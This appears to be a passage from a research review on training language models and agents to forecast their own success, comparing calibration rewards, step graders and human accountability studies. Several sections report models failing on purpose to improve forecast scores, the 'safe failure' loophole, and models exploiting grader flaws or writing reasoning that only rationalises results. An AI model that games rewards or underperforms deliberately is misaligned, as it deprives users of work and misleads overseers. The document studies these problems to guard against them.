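| Success plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This matches the calculation, in which failing on purpose increases the expected reward only when success is unlikely. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer this to a wrong answer, but the model was also giving up on questions it could have answered.

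The loophole didn't always lead to deliberate failure. Both risky rewards (the doubled penalty and the log score) destroyed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it only slightly on another, even for hard problems that the model usually got wrong. Tan and colleagues do not settle why the results differed. A provably safe reward can also lower accuracy in practice. One that they designed to strongly discourage overconfidence cut accuracy on the easier problems in the first set from 53% to 33%.

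They also varied how severely the reward punished overconfidence compared with underconfidence, while ensuring that reporting its true confidence remained a model's best strategy. The models' remaining errors were mostly in the direction that the reward punished less. A developer who worries more about accepting broken patches than about rejecting good ones could therefore choose a reward that punishes overconfidence more, so that the model's errors tend towards underconfidence.

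### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets, which included trivia, mathematics and science.

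| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Success only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Success only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The success-trained model scored as it would have by claiming near-certainty on every HotpotQA question. Its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, and its AUROC is no better than guessing. Stating 63% confidence every time would have lowered its Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23. RLCR reached 0.21, so most of the improvement could have come from lowering every estimate. The rest came from better distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, as the rise in AUROC shows.

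The classifier in the table is a second model trained to predict whether the success-trained model's answers were right. On HotpotQA it did nearly as well as RLCR, so a developer who only needs good estimates on familiar questions could leave the original model unchanged. On unfamiliar datasets its ECE was also close to RLCR's, but it was clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model predicting its own correctness can use the internal representations that produced the answer.

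Calibration was still much weaker on unfamiliar datasets than on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.21 instead of 0.03. The RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question, so its probabilities added up to more than 100%. In a second model, trained on mathematics problems, RLCR reduced ECE compared with success-only training, from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Accuracy hardly changed on mathematics and fell from 52.5% to 50.9% on other subjects.

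### The reward and the written analysis

RLCR models answer the question, write an analysis of their uncertainty, and then state a confidence. Damani and colleagues tested both HotpotQA models with and without the analysis to separate its effect from that of the reward.

| Calibration reward in training | Written analysis | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Average length (tokens), HotpotQA |
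|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 62.1% | 249 |
| Yes | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 61.7% | 113 |
| No | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 62.3% | 224 |
| No | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 63.0% | 92 |

The reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE) far more than the analysis did. On HotpotQA, the reward lowered ECE by 0.31 with the analysis and by 0.28 without it. The analysis lowered ECE by 0.06 with the reward and by 0.03 without it. On unfamiliar datasets, the analysis helped a little more in the success-trained model, lowering ECE by 0.07.

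The comparison between the four rows is imperfect because Damani and colleagues switched the analysis on or off only during testing. The model in the second row had written analyses throughout its training and may have kept some of the benefit, while the success-trained model had never practised writing them. Training two more models, one with only the reward and one with only the analysis, would make the comparison fairer.

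The reward depended only on the model's answer and its stated confidence, so this was outcome accountability for both success and forecast accuracy. Training could still change how the model wrote its analyses, because it reinforces everything in a high-scoring response. But nobody graded the analyses, so a poor one followed by a well-judged confidence number received the same reward as a good one. The experiment therefore can't show what process accountability would add.

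The weak effect of analysis alone fits a result from much larger agents. *OWE-Bench* prompted each model to name the main risk to its work and told it that the hidden tests differed from the ones it had used. Both should have lowered its forecast, but every model's average forecast was still too high. *OWE-Bench* didn't test the models without these instructions, so the instructions may have helped somewhat.

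### Averaging over confidence targets

RLCR's reward also follows from the confidence targets that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes. A model given such a target should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first put a random target in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty for wrong answers. Their model did not follow the target, and it refused too many questions even when the target was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty. They attribute this to noise from constantly changing targets. The same problem arose for He and colleagues, who got a model to follow its targets by changing how the training algorithm scales rewards.

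Wu and colleagues instead had the model state its confidence and considered how it would act under every possible target. A model that states 70% would answer under targets up to 70% and abstain under higher ones. They rescaled the rewards so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1 under target t. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a stated confidence of q then earns 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. These rewards are the same as RLCR's, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². Giving some targets more weight produces other proper rewards, so a developer can emphasise the levels of risk that matter most.

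A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on mathematics with a reward for accurate confidence. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.03, compared with 0.22 after success-only training. Its accuracy was 76%, compared with 71%. On 100 harder problems, its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56.

The trained model then answered obscure factual questions, a kind of task it had not trained on. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers independently of knowledge. The rise in AUROC supports some transfer, but with only about 6% of its answers correct, a calibration error of 0.46 means the model was still extremely overconfident.

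They also tested a critic, a separate network that predicts rewards during training. On the harder mathematics problems, the critic's predictions were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an error of 0.06. On the factual questions they were worse, with an error of 0.67. Together with the results from Damani and colleagues' classifier, this suggests that training a model to make its own forecasts is mainly an advantage on unfamiliar tasks.

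### Search agents that stopped trying

RLCR reduced accuracy in at least one later experiment. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used RLCR to train agents that search a copy of Wikipedia before answering. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model on questions like those it was trained on.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
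| Success only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 0.519 |
| Success minus squared error (RLCR) | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 0.091 |
| Success minus a third of the squared error | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 0.313 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 0.303 |

The RLCR agent had by far the best forecasts but answered about half as many questions correctly. Someone who looked only at calibration and discrimination would have chosen it. An agent can predict its results very well by giving up on every question it isn't sure of and reporting a confidence of 0, so measures of self-prediction should be reported with the success rate.

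RLCR never makes deliberate failure the best policy, but it gives little extra reward for success when the model's stated confidence is low. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90%, 0.2 at 10%, and nothing at 0%. A model that has learned to state 0% on hard questions gets no reward for answering one correctly, so it has little chance to learn that it could do better. Xuan and colleagues call this the "safe failure" loophole.

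Their margin-separated reward fixes this by giving at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. When its two weights are equal, it is the same as RLCR with a larger reward for success. Accuracy recovered, but expected calibration error (ECE) was more than three times RLCR's.

Other experiments found no such loss. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) also trained 7-billion-parameter search agents with RLCR. The agents' average accuracy was 36.7%, compared with 37.0% for success-only training. Tan and colleagues kept accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model that did not search. They left out the step in the training algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation, which He and colleagues had blamed for models ignoring confidence targets. The omission may have helped, but this is only a guess. In Xuan and colleagues' own tests, however, a larger model's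 accuracy rose on one familiar dataset but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on an unfamiliar one.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, and they train accuracy and calibration separately. On mathematics and programming, their method matched the accuracy of success-only training and was better calibrated than the alternatives they tried. The conflict they describe is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best policy a model could reach, not how easily training reaches it.

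*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method in which a model gives several answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. With three answers, each correct one earns 1 and the squared error in each confidence counts only a third, so success again outweighs calibration. The model's first answer was right more often than single-answer RLCR's on programming tasks (48% against 27%) but less often on medical diagnosis (43% against 55%). A coding agent could offer several patches this way, each with an estimate of its chance of success.

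### Confidence after searching and after running code

Training with a tool can raise or lower a model's confidence in its wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues looked at questions their model got wrong with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 88% without a search tool and 95% after success-only training with one. On problems from the 2024 AIME, it was 97% without a code tool and 87% after training with one. The researchers think the tools differ because a search nearly always returns something, even if it is useless, whereas faulty code often produces an error message.

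Code tools did not make the agents well calibrated. With the margin-separated reward, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on an easier set of problems, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the 2024 AIME. A coding agent might likewise learn reasonable estimates for routine bugs but remain badly overconfident about hard ones.

Xu and colleagues asked their search agents to state their confidence after the last search and again after answering. For each rating, they added a reward proportional to the confidence if the answer was right and subtracted the same amount if it was wrong. Averaged over eight datasets, ECE fell from 0.518 to 0.178 and AUROC rose from 0.552 to 0.712, with no loss of accuracy.

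Their reward isn't proper. It only counts confidence between 10% and 90%, and a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by claiming 90%, because its expected reward rises with its stated confidence whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The reward therefore mainly teaches a model to tell which answers are more likely right than wrong. Recalibrating the success-trained agent's estimates afterwards gave an even lower ECE, 0.151, but left AUROC at 0.538. A team that only wanted estimates at the right level could have recalibrated instead of training with this reward.

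### Agents that forecast at every step

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closest to addressing whether an agent can learn to predict its own success over a long task. A 7-billion-parameter agent carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At every step, it chose an action and stated its chance of eventually completing the task. In training, it attempted each task six times, and the reward combined task success with the squared error of every forecast.

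Hathidara tried four variants of this reward. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while a control agent rewarded for success and correct formatting stayed at 0.43. The agent completed about 19% to 20% of tasks before and after training, so it did not improve its forecasts by failing more often.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from lower estimates. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the variant. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts lasted longer. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

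Training also improved discrimination. AUROC on the first three steps of an attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and between 56% and 66% did afterwards. Hathidara focused on early steps because long attempts usually fail, so an agent can score well over a whole run just by lowering its estimate as time passes.

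The agent had learned which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the trained agents' early estimates distinguished them no better than before training. Hathidara had chosen this test in advance, and none of the rewards passed it. Such an agent could help a team decide which bugs to delegate, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to stop an attempt that has started badly.

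In a second text-based game, training did improve the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, but not over the whole run. The agent also completed 26% of tasks instead of 15%. Hathidara trained each online variant only once, so differences between variants or games could be partly due to chance.

If the reward for a series of forecasts depends only on their average, an agent that states 80% and then 20% scores the same as one that states 50% twice. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that an agent does best by reporting its true confidence at every step if each forecast receives its own proper score and the weights are fixed in advance. They suggest giving early forecasts more weight because early mistakes can affect every later step. Their proof assumes that the agent's behaviour stays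 the same, so it applies when the scores are used to measure forecasts, but it doesn't rule out deliberate failure when they are used for training.

Some training methods reward an agent's forecasts in ways that could affect how it acts. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) uses a calibration reward to score step-by-step estimates against the final result, then uses the same estimates as a reward for the agent's actions. An agent could earn more by inflating its estimates, so the method relies on the calibration reward to prevent this. In *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent earns a bonus when a forecast it chose to trust comes true, even if it predicted that a check would fail, so it is rewarded for recognising a fault in its own code. In principle, it could also earn the bonus by running checks it already knows will fail, unless the reward for finishing the task deters it.

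## Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

RLCR and similar rewards score a model's answer and stated confidence, but not the reasoning it writes before them. A process reward model can score that reasoning. It is a second model, usually also a language model, that grades each step of a solution. Suppose a coding agent finds the faulty function, misunderstands what the function returns, and writes a patch that happens to pass the tests. A reward based only on success would give the agent full marks, but a good process reward model would give the mistaken step a low score.

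### Grading each step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and trained two kinds of grader that scored solutions after every step. One was trained on whether each solution's final answer was right, and the other on labels from people who had marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions.

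Models that learned from final answers got about as many answers wrong (23.5%) as models that imitated worked solutions written by people (22.3%), but their reasoning differed. When models were trained directly on whether their final answers were right, without worked solutions to imitate, at least 12.4% of their correct answers came from solutions with a mistake in the reasoning. Training with scores from a grader that had learned from final answers reduced this to 5.5%. A model that learned from both worked solutions and a grader based on people's marks reached 3.8%. These figures are rough because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Depending on how the disagreements are counted, the 12.4% could be anything from 2% to 23%.

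Step grading has since spread well beyond arithmetic. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the sources of grades into people, automatic methods and mixtures of the two. A common automatic method has a model finish the solution many times from each step, then grades the step by how often the model reaches the right answer.

The recurring problem is that a model in training can learn to get higher scores from the grader instead of reasoning better. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that when models are trained directly on a grader's scores for each step, they exploit the grader's flaws. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that operate mobile apps, and its method rewards them for reaching milestones that a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may learn to "sound correct while becoming less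 reliable".

Developers now also train models using other language models as general judges, often with written criteria. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way, and notes that neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge made by the company they work for. It found the first wrong step in a solution more reliably than a dedicated step grader did, even though it had no training on step labels.

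Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared a success-only reward with a combined reward that gave failed attempts up to half a point, depending on how far they got before the first error. They trained a small model on 1,758 mathematics problems that it mostly failed. When all eight of its attempts at a problem are wrong, the success-only reward is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from that problem. After training, the model solved 75.7% of a standard problem set with the combined reward and 75.3% with the success-only reward, a difference well within chance. The researchers did not ask the trained model how confident it was, so the experiment can't show which reward leads to better self-prediction.

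### Good steps and accurate estimates

Rewarding an agent for good steps does not reward it for accurately estimating its chance of success. If it works sensibly towards a fix that has a 60% chance of working, a step grader gives it the same score whether it states 60% or 95%. An agent that works carelessly can also forecast very well, by stating a 5% chance of success. To hold an agent accountable for how it reached its estimate, an examiner would have to grade its reasoning about uncertainty, such as whether it checked that a test it passed covers the fault.

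A step grader's score can estimate either whether the steps so far are correct or whether the final answer will be, and the two are easy to confuse. The arithmetic experiment used one grader of each kind. Oddly, the second grader's scores agreed better with the human labels for steps than with the final answers it had learned to predict. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their dataset.

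In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate step grades are when read as probabilities of success. They took partial solutions to mathematics problems, had the model that wrote each one continue it many times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. The graders' scores were usually too high, especially on hard problems. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the main grader's ECE was between 0.24 and 0.51, depending on which model was solving them.

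One reason is that the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong model may complete a promising start that a weak one would get wrong, but the grader is given only the text. Park and colleagues therefore retrained the grader's last layer on the observed success rates. It then predicted low, middle and high estimates instead of a single number, so a cautious user could take the low one. On the AIME problems, ECE fell below 0.10 for all six models, although the weakest model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, so a constant forecast near zero would also have done well for it. Methods that only rescale the scores did worse on these problems because they can't take the question into account.

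Park and colleagues used the grader's estimate to decide how many attempts, up to 64, a model should make at each problem. Because of the errors in the original scores, the method nearly always stopped after one attempt. On an easier set of problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters then solved 47%, compared with 64% when it always made 64 attempts. With the retrained grader, it solved 62% using about a third of the attempts.

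The same caution applies to Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge. On the hard problems, it gave the model's answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were right. An agent that learned its confidence from such a judge could become overconfident too.

### A reward with two confidences

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, come closest to combining process and outcome in a reward for self-prediction. Their model solves a problem and then states two confidences, one that its reasoning is correct and one that its answer is correct. Let a be its confidence in the answer and r its confidence in the reasoning. The reward is

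- for a right answer: 1 − (1 − a)² − λ₁(a − r)²
- for a wrong answer: −a² − λ₂r²

Without the last term in each line, this is RLCR. The λ₁ term penalises a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and the λ₂ term penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The aim is for a model to report high confidence in an answer only if it also reports high confidence in the reasoning behind it.

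Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six unfamiliar sets of questions, which covered factual knowledge and more complex reasoning.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
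| Llama-8B | RLCR | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

ECE fell in all three models, and accuracy was slightly higher than with RLCR. But the training method is still outcome accountability rather than process accountability, because nobody graded the reasoning during training. The model reports its own confidence in its reasoning, and the reward compares that confidence only with the final answer and with the model's other reported confidence. A model that reasons badly but gets the right answer isn't penalized for reporting high confidence in its reasoning.

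### What the formula rewards

Lee and Lee do not give the following calculation, but it follows from their formula. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

2pa − a² − pλ₁(a − r)² − (1 − p)λ₂r².

Suppose both weights are 1. For any a, the best choice of r is then pa. Substituting this turns the expected reward into 2pa − a²(1 + p(1 − p)), which is highest at

a = p / (1 + p(1 − p)).

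A model with a 50% chance of being right therefore does best by stating 0.5/1.25 = 40%. High confidence in the reasoning lowers the score when the answer is wrong, so the model reduces r to limit the loss. The penalty for a gap between a and r then leads it to lower a towards r.

Lee and Lee used smaller weights, 0.4 for λ₁ and 0.15 for λ₂. With general weights, the best answer confidence is p/(1 + k), where k = p(1 − p)λ₁λ₂ / (pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ₂).

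| True chance of being right | Best a, both weights 1 | Best r, both weights 1 | Best a, actual weights | Best r, actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 25% | 7% | 28% | 15% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 47% | 34% |
| 70% | 58% | 40% | 67% | 58% |
| 90% | 83% | 74% | 89% | 85% |

With the actual weights, the best answer confidence is at most about 3 points too low, so the reward is not strictly proper but is close. It also gives no reason to fail on purpose, because the best expected reward is p times a, which rises with p, whereas deliberate failure earns 0.

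Tan and colleagues require that a confidence reward make honest reports and best effort the best policy. RL-ARC does this for best effort but narrowly fails to do it for honest reports.

### How much of the gain is lower confidence

A built-in understatement of at most 3 points can't fully explain a fall in ECE of 4, 5 or 9 points. Training could still have lowered confidence in other ways, and several of Lee and Lee's results suggest it did.

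They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each penalty alone. With only the penalty on wrong answers, ECE on the unfamiliar questions was 0.15, lower than with both penalties. With only the penalty for a gap, it was 0.21, no better than RLCR's 0.20. Yet in the formula, the penalty on wrong answers doesn't directly affect the answer confidence. When that penalty is used alone (λ₁ = 0), the best a is exactly p, and the best r is zero on every question, whatever the quality of the reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the model writes both confidences together, so training that lowers one also lowers the other. If so, the most effective part of RL-ARC trains the model to report equally low confidence in all of its reasoning.

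The results for individual question sets fit this. Lower confidence should improve calibration where a model is often wrong and worsen it where the model is usually right. With RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B answered 67% to 89% of the questions correctly in three sets, and its ECE was worse than with RLCR on all three. On StrategyQA, ECE was 0.19 with RL-ARC and 0.09 with RLCR. In each of the other eight sets, the model answered at most 61% correctly, and its ECE was better with RL-ARC. AUROC on the unfamiliar questions was 0.54 with both rewards, so discrimination did not improve.

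To check whether a flatter spread of confidence could explain their results, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the trained model's confidences among the questions. On unfamiliar questions, the shuffled confidences had an ECE of 0.19 and a Brier score of 0.27, compared with 0.16 and 0.26 for the originals. They conclude that the change in spread doesn't explain all of the gain. But the shuffled confidences, which contain no information about which answers are right, still scored slightly better than RLCR's unshuffled confidences (0.20 and 0.28).

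The shuffling test is also too easy to pass, because shuffling makes all the variation in the estimates random, which raises calibration error. A fairer comparison would give every question in a set the model's average confidence for that set. The ECE of this flat forecast can never be higher than that of the original estimates. Someone who knew the success rate on each set and always stated it would have had an average Brier score of about 0.21, better than RL-ARC's 0.26.

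The results for the larger Qwen model support RL-ARC more strongly. Its AUROC rose slightly on all six unfamiliar sets, from 0.66 to 0.69 on average, which a uniform fall in confidence can't produce. Its ECE also mostly held steady or improved on the sets that were easy for it. For this model, part of the gain seems to come from better separation of likely errors from correct answers. For the other two, AUROC did not change, and lower confidence is the simplest explanation for the gain.

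The choice of weights mattered too. Lee and Lee tried six combinations on Qwen2.5-7B. When an answer has a 50% chance of being right, three of the combinations reward understating that chance by 2.4 to 3.5 points, and these gave an ECE of 0.16 or 0.17. The other three reward understating it by less than 2 points and gave an ECE of 0.19 or 0.20, about the same as RLCR. Six results, apparently from one training run each, are thin evidence, but they are consistent.

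After training, Lee and Lee had a language model judge the reasoning. According to its verdicts, RL-ARC's confidence in its reasoning had become better calibrated, and it gave fewer right answers with faulty reasoning. Lee and Lee acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes. Its verdicts also played no part in the reward, so they don't show what would happen if an examiner's grade counted toward it.

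### Scoring confidence at several points

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared calibration rewards given at the end of the reasoning with calibration rewards given along the way. The researchers interrupted a 7-billion-parameter model at several points, made it answer immediately several times, and recorded how often it was right. A small added network used the model's internal activity to estimate its chance of being right. The reward depended on how well these estimates matched the results.

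The estimates were scored in two ways, by squared error and by a margin reward. The margin reward depended on the gap in confidence between points from which the model usually succeeded and points from which it usually failed. The accuracy in the table is an average over the three sets of mathematics problems.

| Calibration reward | ECE, OlympiadBench | ECE, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2025 | Average accuracy |
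|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (success only) | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.195 | 47.3% |
| Squared error, at the end | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 | 47.5% |
| Squared error, at several points | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 | 46.4% |
| Margin, at the end | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.201 | 43.7% |
| Margin, at several points | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 | 47.1% |

Scoring at several points gave a lower ECE than scoring only at the end under both rules. For the squared error, much of this advantage arose because end-only scoring raised ECE above the level from success-only training. Scoring at several points brought it roughly back to that level on two of the three sets. Only the margin reward at several points clearly beat success-only training on all three. Each AIME set has just 30 problems, so small differences there mean little.

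Nobody judged whether the reasoning was sound, although the title calls this process supervision. The estimates were checked against results at every point, so this is more frequent outcome accountability for forecast accuracy, much like Hathidara's household agent with its forecast at every step. The added network produced the estimates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's own stated confidence would improve.

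### An independent grade for self-assessment

Only one of these methods rewards a model for the quality of its self-criticism as judged by a separate grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs. They first trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to an expert's.

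The verifier could still receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the flaws it cited were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that grade. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores for the proofs became no more accurate.

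This is the most direct evidence available on the effect of grading the reasoning as well as scoring the estimate, and it suggests that the reasons improve but the estimates do not. But the second grader's grades were used both to reward the improvement and to measure it, so some of the rise may be better compliance with that grader. The verifier was also judging other models' proofs, not predicting its own success.

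Shao and colleagues then applied the scheme to self-assessment. When they asked the proof-writing model to judge its own work, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They had it write a proof, an analysis of the proof and a score for itself, and rewarded it with

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the analysis).

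This scoring combines hybrid accountability for the self-assessment with a reward for success. A model that writes a flawed proof and honestly explains what is wrong gets up to 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is complete gets 0. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so failing on purpose would lower the model's score.

The reward doesn't require a probability, though, and it measures accuracy by the absolute difference between the two scores, which is not a proper scoring rule.

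When the trained model wrote 32 proofs for each problem, the verifier rated the proof with the highest self-score above the average. On problems it failed to solve fully, the model usually identified the real faults. But Shao and colleagues did not train versions with only the self-score or only the graded analysis, so the improvement could come from any part of the reward. They also report no calibration figures for the self-scores.

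### The missing comparison

No known study has compared how well the same model predicts its own success after training with a process reward, an outcome reward or both. The forecasting tournament made this comparison with people, but they predicted world events rather than their own success.

Research on forecasting agents is moving toward scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes rewarding agents for meeting written criteria for good research, as an alternative to rewarding correct forecasts, and says earlier work leaves open which criteria suit forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a reward based on a single result can lead a model to write reasoning that merely rationalises the result. Unlike agents that predict their own success, these agents forecast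 events they can't influence.

A fair test would also need process accountability that depends less on the outcome than it does in DeepSeekMath-V2, where a careful analysis gets no reward if the self-score is completely wrong. Luck therefore still affects the reward for reasoning. The tournament's raters graded explanations without seeing the probability attached to them. An examiner could likewise grade an agent's reasoning about uncertainty before the tests run. The examiner would have to be good at spotting neglected risks, but the step graders that Park and colleagues tested tended to be too optimistic themselves.

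## Whether scrutiny changes the reasoning or only what is said

An examiner who grades an agent's reasoning about its chance of success usually sees only what the agent wrote. Lerner and Tetlock asked whether accountability changes how people think or merely what they say they think, and the same question arises for agents. The argument against relying on process accountability runs like this:

1. An examiner of process usually judges an account of the reasoning, because the reasoning itself is out of sight.
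2. People adapt their accounts to suit an audience, or to defend what they have already said.
3. A language model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer.
4. Rewarding or penalising the written reasoning can change the text while the behaviour continues.
5. Grading an agent's explanation of its confidence could therefore make the explanation more cautious without making the estimate more accurate.

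There are objections to every step. The conclusion is also an inference, since no known experiment has tested it on an agent's forecasts of its own success.

### Reasons written for an audience

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant whose views were consistently liberal, consistently conservative, or unknown to them. Half of the participants listed their thoughts on each issue before giving an opinion, and the other half listed them afterwards.

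The table shows how complex the listed thoughts were and how liberal the opinions were, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Liberalism of opinion, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Liberalism of opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 4.80 | 1.64 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 4.68 | 1.39 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 5.49 | 1.32 | 4.71 |
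| Conservative | 1.76 | 4.37 | 1.47 | 4.67 |

Accountability made people's thinking more complex only if they wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion and did not know the listener's views. People who wrote first and knew the listener's views shifted their opinions toward those views. When people had already given an opinion, accountability led them to write simpler thoughts, mostly reasons why they were right. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering, and people who stayed anonymous did not do it.

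An agent that has reported a 92% chance of success and must then defend that number is in a similar position to the people who gave their opinion first. If the comparison holds, an examiner should ask for the agent's reasons before its estimate.

But people's thinking also changed in the same experiment. People expecting a liberal listener wrote down more liberal thoughts, even though the experimenters had promised to keep those thoughts confidential. People's opinions moved towards the listener's only when they wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions. If they had simply been flattering the listener, the order should not have mattered. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that people were trying to see the issue from the listener's side. Adjusting for the listed thoughts reduced the shift in opinion but did not remove it, so some of the shift may still have been for show.

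A sincere change in thinking can also be a bad one. In the experiment on predicting grades, Tetlock and Boettger read what accountable students had written about the irrelevant facts. One decided that a cheerful student was probably superficial and would therefore get poor grades. Another took playing sport occasionally as a sign that a student was energetic and would get good grades. These students seem to have believed their reasons, and a grader who rewarded thoroughness might have approved of those reasons.

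In that experiment, the effect of accountability on students' predictions depended on the evidence. Accountable students were also less confident on average (4.4 against 4.7), but this drop did not detectably depend on the evidence. Accountability may therefore have changed how students made predictions while simply lowering the confidence they reported.

People also choose reasons that are easy to defend. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agencies, found that accountable managers sometimes emphasised information their colleagues would accept over the most accurate information. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accountable for their process fell for the decoy effect, where adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Being better than the decoy is an easy reason to give for choosing an option. The National Academies also list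 reasoning that sounds plausible but is unsound among the possible effects of accountability.

Tetlock described to Government Executive one way to tell whether scrutiny has changed people's reasoning or only what they say. If they move towards an audience's view and snap back once the audience has gone, he calls the change an "elastic-band shift". This test needs adapting for agents, because an agent that lowers its estimates in response to a prompt will return to its old ones in a new session without that prompt, whatever the prompt did to its reasoning. The test makes more sense for a model *trained* under examination, because a researcher can collect its estimates later without mentioning an examiner.

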